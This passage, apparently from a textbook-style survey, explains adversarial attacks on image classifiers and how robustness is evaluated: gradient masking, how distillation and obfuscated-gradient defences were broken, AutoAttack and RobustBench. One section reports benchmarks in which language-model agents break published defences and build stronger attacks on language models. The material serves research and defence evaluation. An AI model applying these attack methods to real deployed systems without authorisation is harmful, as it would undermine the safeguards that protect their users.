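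The probabilities do change, and at the starting image class 2 now has a probability of about exp(−1000), or 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly (1, 0, 0). The cross-entropy gradient weights the slopes of the logits by p₁ − 1, p₂ and p₃, which are now all zero.

| Attack | Effect of the larger logits |
|---|---|
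| JSMA on probabilities | Every derivative rounds to zero, so the attack has no pixel to choose |
| JSMA on logits | Every saliency score is a million times larger, so the ranking is the same |
| DeepFool on logits | The estimated distances are the same |
| FGSM or PGD, cross-entropy for the true class | The gradient rounds to zero, so the input doesn't move |
| PGD, difference of logits | The slope is 10,000 instead of 10, so the sign is the same |
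| PGD, DLR loss | The loss is still −0.5 |
| Score-based, from rounded probabilities | Nearby inputs all return (1, 0, 0) |
| Label-only | Every answer is the same as before |

Rounding causes all the failures. FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, so in exact arithmetic a slope of 10⁻⁴³⁰ would work as well as a slope of 5. A random start helps PGD only if it lands where the original gap between the top two logits is below about 0.1.

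An attack can also fail because of how the software computes the loss. In a targeted attack, the cross-entropy gradient gives the target class a weight of −1 and the current class a weight of 1, so it doesn't vanish if the software computes the loss directly from the logits. If the software rounds the probabilities before taking their logarithm, it has to compute log 0, and the attack fails.

An attacker who knows the weights can divide the logits by 1,000, attack the rescaled classifier with any method, and submit the resulting inputs to the original classifier.

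A defence from 2026 uses a similar idea against attackers who see only scores. Random Logit Scaling, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes it, multiplies the logits by a random factor between 0.5 and 10. The scores then vary even when the input doesn't, which makes it hard to estimate slopes. But the labels never change, so a label-only attack works as before. In principle, a score-based attacker could also cancel the factor, because it drops out of the ratio

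(log p₁ − log p₂) / (log p₁ − log p₃)

Such a defence may make an attack more expensive, but it can't raise robust accuracy.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence of this kind came from the group that developed the 2015 attack. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that distillation cut the success rate of adversarial attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%, and shrank the gradients the attack relied on by a factor of 10³⁰.

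Defensive distillation adds a temperature T to the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

The developer trains one network at a high temperature T, say 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The developer then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 when using it.

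At T = 100, the network needs logits of (200, 100, 0) to produce the probabilities that (2, 1, 0) would give at T = 1, so training makes the logits larger. When T is set back to 1, the probability of class 2 is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. In most cases, the distilled network's smaller probabilities rounded to zero.

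In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also withstood FGSM. The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke it with a modified version of JSMA. They made three changes:

1. They divided the logits by T before applying softmax, which restored the derivatives of the probabilities.
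2. They scored each pixel by the difference between its effects on the target class and on the other classes, instead of the product.
3. They chose one pixel at a time instead of a pair.

On a distilled MNIST network, the original attack reached the target class in 0.45% of attempts. The modified attack succeeded in 96.4% of attempts, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner caution that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they tuned the attack for distilled networks. Still, the distilled network was not much harder to attack.

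The logit-difference attacks from their next paper succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. The table gives the average size of the change for random target classes:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

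Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes were about 80% larger on the distilled network. But even these changes are small, and the original claim for distillation was that attacks almost never succeed.

It is unclear why the logit version of JSMA failed on distilled networks for Carlini and Wagner but not for Wiyatno and Xu. Multiplying all the logits by one factor doesn't change the ranking in the attack's saliency map, so larger logits alone can't magnify the map's flaw, contrary to Carlini and Wagner's explanation. If this version does fail, distillation must also change the logits in some other way.

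Second, dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM succeed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. An attack can fail for more than one reason, so fixing the most obvious one may not make it work.

### Obfuscated gradients

Distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial inputs that still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defence's design. They describe three kinds and an attack for each.

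Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step without a useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect and the slope is zero. An attacker can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the defended classifier with the rounding but computes the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. If the loss has a slope of 5 at the rounded value of 0.5, the attack uses 5 and keeps brightening the pixel. Once the pixel passes 0.55, it rounds to 0.6 and the loss rises.

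Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the input or the network at random. Suppose the slope of the loss for some pixel is either 4 or −2, with equal probability. The average slope is 1, so brightening the pixel raises the loss on average, but a single sample has the wrong sign half the time. The average of 100 samples has the wrong sign less than once in a thousand times. This averaging is called Expectation over Transformation.

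Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs many rounds of computation on the input, for example to move it towards typical images. The chain rule multiplies so many factors that the gradient becomes too small or too large to be useful. The attacker avoids differentiating through these rounds by writing the input as x = h(z), where h produces only inputs that the rounds would leave unchanged, and searching over z.

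Athalye and colleagues tested these attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. They left out defences with proofs. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of these, 5% for one and 9% for another, although some of the figures exclude adversarial training that the inventors had added to their defence. The seventh, an MNIST defence, kept 55% accuracy. According to Athalye and colleagues, the principle behind it gives no protection, and only imperfections in practice stop the ideal attack from working.

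The other two defences train on adversarial inputs. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, and a related method kept 15% with a budget of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in the defence of Mądry and colleagues. Its 47% is an upper estimate, like every result of an attack, but it is better supported than the scores of the other seven defences because the gradients did lead to errors on many images.

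### Attacks adapted to one defence

An adaptive attack is designed, or at least modified, for a particular defence. Dividing the logits by T is a simple example. The attacker finds the part of the defence that stopped the standard attack, then removes, replaces or averages over it during the search.

The attacker then checks that each resulting input is within the budget and that the complete defence mislabels it. With these checks, a crude gradient approximation can make the search miss errors, but it can't make the search report false ones.

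Showing that a defence is robust is harder than breaking it, because it means ruling out every attack rather than finding one that works. Since nobody can test every possible attack, Carlini and Wagner advise defenders to find out why an attack failed and to look for an argument that nobody could adapt it to succeed. They also point out that JSMA's inventors never claimed it was optimal, so withstanding it is little evidence of robustness to other attacks. A certificate avoids the problem because it covers every allowed input, whatever method the attacker uses.

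### Warning signs

Some results are impossible for an ideal attack, so they show that the search has gone wrong. Athalye and colleagues list five:

| Result | Why it can't happen with an ideal attack |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | An iterative attack can take the same single step and then continue |
| A query attack beats a gradient attack | An attacker who knows the whole model can also run every query attack |
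| Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget | The attacker can replace the image with one that the classifier puts in another class |
| Random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses | An ideal attack finds an error whenever one exists |
| A larger budget doesn't raise success | The larger perturbation set contains the smaller one, and usually many more errors |

The unlimited-budget test is especially useful because the correct result is known in advance. Robust accuracy must be zero unless the classifier gives every input the same label. A much smaller budget can also provide a test. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, every image can be changed into the same grey image. The classifier can give that image only one label, so with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy is at most 10%.

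Random sampling can reveal that a gradient attack is working badly. If 100,000 random points include an error, errors probably fill a noticeable share of the perturbation set, and a gradient attack should not miss them all. A sample without errors is little evidence of robustness, because errors can fill a tiny share of the set and still be easy for an attack to find, as described in the previous section.

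In the scaled-logit example, PGD with the cross-entropy loss would trigger several of these warnings. It would fail at every budget, while a label-only attack would succeed.

The list has become a standard check, but passing it doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) note in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and argue that the signs don't cover every case of obfuscation. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the signs might not be complete.

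*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (November 2026) shows both the use and the limits of such checks. It compares PGD with SPSA, a query attack that estimates the gradient by changing all the features at once in random directions. The comparison exposed gradient masking in one type of model, which the paper calls Laplace RFC. SPSA was weaker than PGD against the other types, and the paper takes this as confirmation that they have no masking.

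SPSA's failure to beat PGD does not rule out gradient masking. For most models, SPSA used 16 samples per gradient estimate on images with 784 features. By the formula for random directions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would be only about 0.14, so SPSA could easily do worse than PGD even if masking partly hindered PGD. Some kinds of masking also stop both attacks. On the scaled-logit network, for example, the cross-entropy loss is flat to the computer's precision, so SPSA would measure no slope either. A label-only attack would be a better check in that case.

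### Canaries in the training data

A proposal from November 2026 looks for weaknesses by changing the training data. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* borrows the idea from privacy research, where auditors plant records called canaries in the data and test how a trained model treats them. The audit has four steps:

1. Choose training images that seem easy to push across the decision boundary.
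2. Replace each image's true label with the most likely wrong one.
3. Train the defended model on the altered data, and keep the canaries to which it gives the wrong label it was taught.
4. Search within the budget for a change that makes the model output the true label again.

To choose the images, the auditor uses a model trained on the original data. Let m be the true class's logit minus the highest wrong one. The score is

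m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁

This score is a linear estimate of the smallest lead the true class can have within an ℓ∞ budget of ε. Images with low scores become canaries.

The table shows results for three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. Canaries made up 1% of the training data.

| Training method | Canaries learned | True label restored | Ordinary attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
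| Mądry and colleagues' | 67.40% | 91.10% | 36.82% |
| MART | 80.60% | 88.59% | 35.49% |
| TRADES | 98.00% | 64.29% | 38.65% |

The second column of results covers only the canaries the model had learned. With Mądry and colleagues' method, half the budget was enough to restore the true label for 61.13% of them. The three models had similar robust accuracy, and adding canaries hardly changed it, so the researchers who proposed the audit conclude that standard evaluations miss systematic failures.

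The gap between 91% and 37% is weaker evidence than it looks. Restoring the true label corrects the classifier's error on the original canary, so the altered canary isn't an adversarial input under any definition that uses true labels. The audit also compares ordinary test images with images that were selected for being near the boundary and whose labels contradict similar images in the training data. A fairer comparison would use correctly labelled images that are equally close to the boundary.

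The rates may partly measure how firmly a model memorises wrong labels. The model trained with TRADES learned almost all of its canaries and lost the fewest to attack, while the model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method learned the fewest and lost the most. The audit still shows that adversarial training can fit a label at one point without making the prediction stable at nearby points, which an average over test images wouldn't reveal.

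The paper also audited two certified defences. With randomized smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images. With CROWN-IBP, which trains networks to have provable bounds, it was 0.0090 for canaries and 0.0459 for ordinary images. The search never restored a true label inside a certified radius, so the certificates passed this test. They also correctly gave smaller radii to the canaries.

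### Can language models break published defences?

Adapting an attack to a defence takes expert work, so many defences are never tested against a good one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this work. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simpler ones from a self-study course. The model receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, which it must alter to fool the classifier. The attack counts as successful if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original value.

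| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

An earlier version of the paper shows where the attempts failed. Carlini and colleagues split the task into four steps and counted how many of the 51 research defences each model got through. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models they tested at that stage, the counts were:

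1. Run the defended classifier correctly: 31.
2. Make it differentiable: 22.
3. Carry out FGSM: 13.
4. Extend it to PGD: 11.

Most of the failures therefore came before the attack had properly started. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the model never found a way around them. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Those defences survived because their software was old, so their survival isn't evidence that their adversarial sets are small.

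Nobody appears to have published scores on this benchmark for models released in 2026, and the scores from 2025 probably understate what current models can do. The closest recent evidence is *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents developed stronger attacks on language models than any existing ones, though without fundamentally new ideas. Tuning the settings of existing attacks also made them substantially stronger, so a defence that withstood an attack at its default settings may have done so only because the attack was badly tuned.

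## Measuring robustness across attacks, norms and budgets

Attacks fail for different reasons, so evaluators often run several and count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. The standard combination is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It needs no tuning, so poorly chosen attack settings can't make a defence look strong.

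### The four parts of AutoAttack

Two of the four parts use APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The initial step size is twice the perturbation budget. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It also does this if the last check did not change the step size and the best loss has not improved since then. This schedule lets APGD explore the perturbation set with large steps before refining the best result with smaller ones.

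AutoAttack runs its parts in this order, each only on the images that have withstood the earlier ones:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat, as DeepFool does, and steps onto it. It looks for the smallest harmful change and also tries nine targets.
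4. Square Attack, the random search described earlier, with up to 5,000 queries.

The targets only guide the search, and any wrong label counts as a success. Nine targets cover all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but fewer than 1% of those on ImageNet.

The table shows the robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured for five defences, named after their inventors:

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
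|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

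Atzmon's network had the scaled-logit problem in practice. Its cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work much better. Square Attack did best on Xiao's network, where FAB never succeeded, and worst on Chan's. On Wang and Zhang's network, the combination beat FAB, the best single attack, by 1.84 percentage points, so about 184 of the 10,000 test images withstood FAB but failed against at least one other attack.

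AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 defended networks without random components. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. AutoAttack combines several attacks, and adding another can't make the estimate worse, because its failures don't cancel the successes of the others.

The combination is reliable only if its attacks don't all fail on the same defence. Three of the four use gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients may leave only Square Attack effective. On Xiao's network, running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered the robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

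### A leaderboard with fixed budgets

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. It uses budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. To keep the results reliable, the leaderboard excludes defences that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem while classifying. AutoAttack also issues a warning if Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks.

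Anyone may submit results from a stronger attack, so each entry has both an accuracy under AutoAttack and a "best known" accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted evaluation has found.

A 2024 network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* leads RobustBench on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, a 2023 network leads with 42.66% robust accuracy. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked both networks first on their datasets, and ranked a Swin-L network first on ImageNet. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so a lack of submissions may partly explain why the lead hasn't changed.

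The choice between the two scores can change who leads. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names a network with MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse adds an operation to a network after training. Attacks that use BPDA to get a usable gradient through this operation lower the score to 73.10%, which puts the network second. The same thing happened each time the leaderboard pairs a MeanSparse network with its original:

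| Original network | Original, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seemed to add one to two percentage points under AutoAttack, but all of the gain disappeared under the adapted attack, so there is no longer evidence that it helps. The result doesn't establish that MeanSparse is harmful, because the original networks might also score lower under further attacks.

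Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how much accuracy a defence loses on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks tested under ℓ∞ were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate on these images than the best undefended network, which scored 99.50%. For the ten most robust, the gap was 5.85 points.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors recognise nearly all of AutoAttack's images at the fixed budget of 8/255, and called the standard test unrealistically strong. But AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about a detector could search for images that also evade it, so the result doesn't show that every adversarial image within the budget is easy to detect.

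### Robustness at every budget

A robustness–perturbation curve replaces the single score with the robust accuracy at every budget:

ρ(ε) = share of test inputs with r(x) > ε

As before, r(x) is the size of the smallest harmful change to x, and it is zero if the network already gets x wrong. The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy and never rises.

Two networks' curves can cross. Suppose that each network classifies five test images correctly, and that the smallest harmful changes, in units of 1/255, are

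- network A: 3, 4, 5, 6, 7
- network B: 1, 2, 6, 10, 12

| Budget | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 100% | 60% |
| 4/255 | 60% | 60% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 40% |

Network A is more robust than network B at a budget of 2/255 but less robust at 8/255, so changing the budget can reverse the ranking.

The area under the curve combines the results at all budgets into one number. It equals the average of r(x), because each image adds to the height of the curve from zero up to its own r(x). The area is 5/255 for network A and 6.2/255 for network B, so B scores higher even though A is better against small changes. Using the area is still a choice about budgets, because it gives them all equal weight, which favours networks that withstand large changes on some images.

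### How close an attack comes to the best known result

Since the true r(x) is usually unknown, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, measure how good an attack's estimates are by comparing them with the smallest change that any attack in a large pool has found for each image. Let S be the area under the attack's curve and S* the area under the curve of these smallest changes. Both areas run from zero to ε₀, the budget at which the second curve reaches zero. The optimality index is

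(ρ(0)·ε₀ − S) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − S*)

It is 1 if the attack matches the best result on every image, and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. For example, suppose that two attacks find these changes for five correctly classified images:

| Attack | Changes found | Area up to ε₀ = 7 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 5, 5, 8, 7 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Second | 5, 4, 6, 6, 9 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| Best of both | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.0 | 1 |

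The combination scores 1 by definition, even if both attacks missed smaller changes. If the true values of r(x) were 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the combination would score 0.6 against them.

To make the comparison fair, AttackBench gives every attack the same number of queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. It also keeps the best result of each run, since many implementations return the last result instead. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors. Implementations of the same attack could give very different results, so an attack's name doesn't fully identify what an evaluator ran.

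### Ensembles built for a query budget

Scionis and colleagues used this index to build combinations of attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026). They started with a pool of seven smallest-change attacks, including σ-zero, with various starting points and target classes. Their algorithm repeatedly gives more queries to the attack that raises the average index most per extra query, until it has used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They built the combinations using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

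The table shows on how many of the 13 the new combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack:

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Standard budget, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The gains over AutoAttack are clearest under ℓ2. For one ImageNet defence with a budget of 3, the 12,000-query combination reduced robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack is slightly better at the standard budget, by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Some of the whole-curve results are also very close, and a few could be wrong because Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets.

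The attacks' query counts are hard to compare. On the held-out defences, AutoAttack averaged between 192 and 7,006 queries per image, depending on the defence and norm. It needs few queries for weak networks because it stops attacking an image once it finds an error. But each run covers only one budget, while the new combinations produce a whole curve across budgets.

Scionis and colleagues also ranked defences with AutoAttack at a range of budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. Networks with similar accuracy can change places easily, so these moves make the standard ranking look more arbitrary than it is. Under ℓ∞, the researchers observed only one pair of defences whose order reversed beyond the standard budget.

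The choice of norm matters more. Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the area under the curve, divided by a constant that is the same for every network. These are the positions of the best CIFAR-10 network for each norm, out of 20:

| Trained against | Rank under ℓ0 | Rank under ℓ1 | Rank under ℓ2 | Rank under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 changes | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 changes | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
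| ℓ2 changes | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ changes | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |

The winner under each norm had been trained against that norm, and the ℓ∞ winner ranked in the bottom half under the other three. A leaderboard that covers only ℓ∞ would therefore be a poor guide to robustness against attacks that change a few pixels a lot.

### What the scores leave out

Every curve from these attacks is an upper estimate of robustness. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, since more queries can only lower the new curve. This comparison doesn't prove that the older defence is more robust, because a better attack could lower its curve too.

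Better attacks keep appearing. *SDM* (May 2026) reports stronger results than APGD, which makes up half of AutoAttack. The attack pool in *Adversarial Frontiers* contains only gradient attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that it can't fairly evaluate defences that mask their gradients.

Norms also leave out many changes that real attackers can make, such as cropping an image. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient, and say that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

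Scoring each network separately also doesn't show whether different networks share weaknesses. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) count how many altered versions of an input an attacker needs to fool a given share of a group of networks, then divide by the size of the group. For a group of ten networks, the score is 0.1 if one altered image fools them all and 1 if each network needs its own. In one experiment, they trained 20 varied MNIST classifiers further on labels from a single teacher network. Afterward, fooling 85% of the classifiers took substantially fewer altered images, but attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before.

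### What a robustness claim must state

A robustness claim has to define the adversarial set and show how thoroughly the evaluator searched it. That takes six items, and leaving out any of them can make a score misleading:

| Item | How much it can matter |
|---|---|
| Comparison label | The CIFAR-10 leader scores 73.71% against the dataset's labels. Against its own original predictions, the same attack results would allow up to 80.03%, because its 6.32% of initial errors could count as robust. |
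| Perturbation set | The ℓ∞ winner in the last table of ranks has a robust accuracy of 66.7% with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but 7.8% with an ℓ1 budget of 12. |
| Goal | If an attacker can reach each of nine wrong classes on a different 5% of images, robust accuracy is 95% against one chosen class and 55% against any error. |
| Attacker's knowledge | A CIFAR-10 defence by Zhang and Xu scores 66.88% under Square Attack alone, which sees only the class scores, and 36.45% under all of AutoAttack. |
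| Attacks run | A CIFAR-10 defence called Stable Neural ODE scores 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when evaluators add attacks built on the network it was based on. |
| Computing power | One ImageNet defence scores 35.2% under ℓ1 after 4,000 queries per image and 32.0% after 12,000. |

The label an evaluation compares predictions with is easy to overlook. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' first MNIST experiment counts an attack as successful if the prediction changes, while RobustBench compares the prediction with the dataset's label, yet both results are called robustness. The description of the perturbation set should include the valid pixel range and the image resolution as well as the norm and budget, and the list of attacks should give the implementation and settings.

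A complete claim for the CIFAR-10 leader would read roughly as follows. The network still predicted the dataset's label on 73.71% of the 10,000 test images when attacked with AutoAttack. The attacker knew the weights, could change each colour value by up to 8/255 within the valid range, and succeeded if the network predicted any wrong label. AutoAttack used up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 score queries per image.

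A verifier can add a lower limit to such a claim. For one small CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard, AutoAttack shows that robust accuracy is at most 32.64%, and a verifier has proved that it is at least 32.24%. That network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leaderboard lists no comparable lower limit for the networks at the top.
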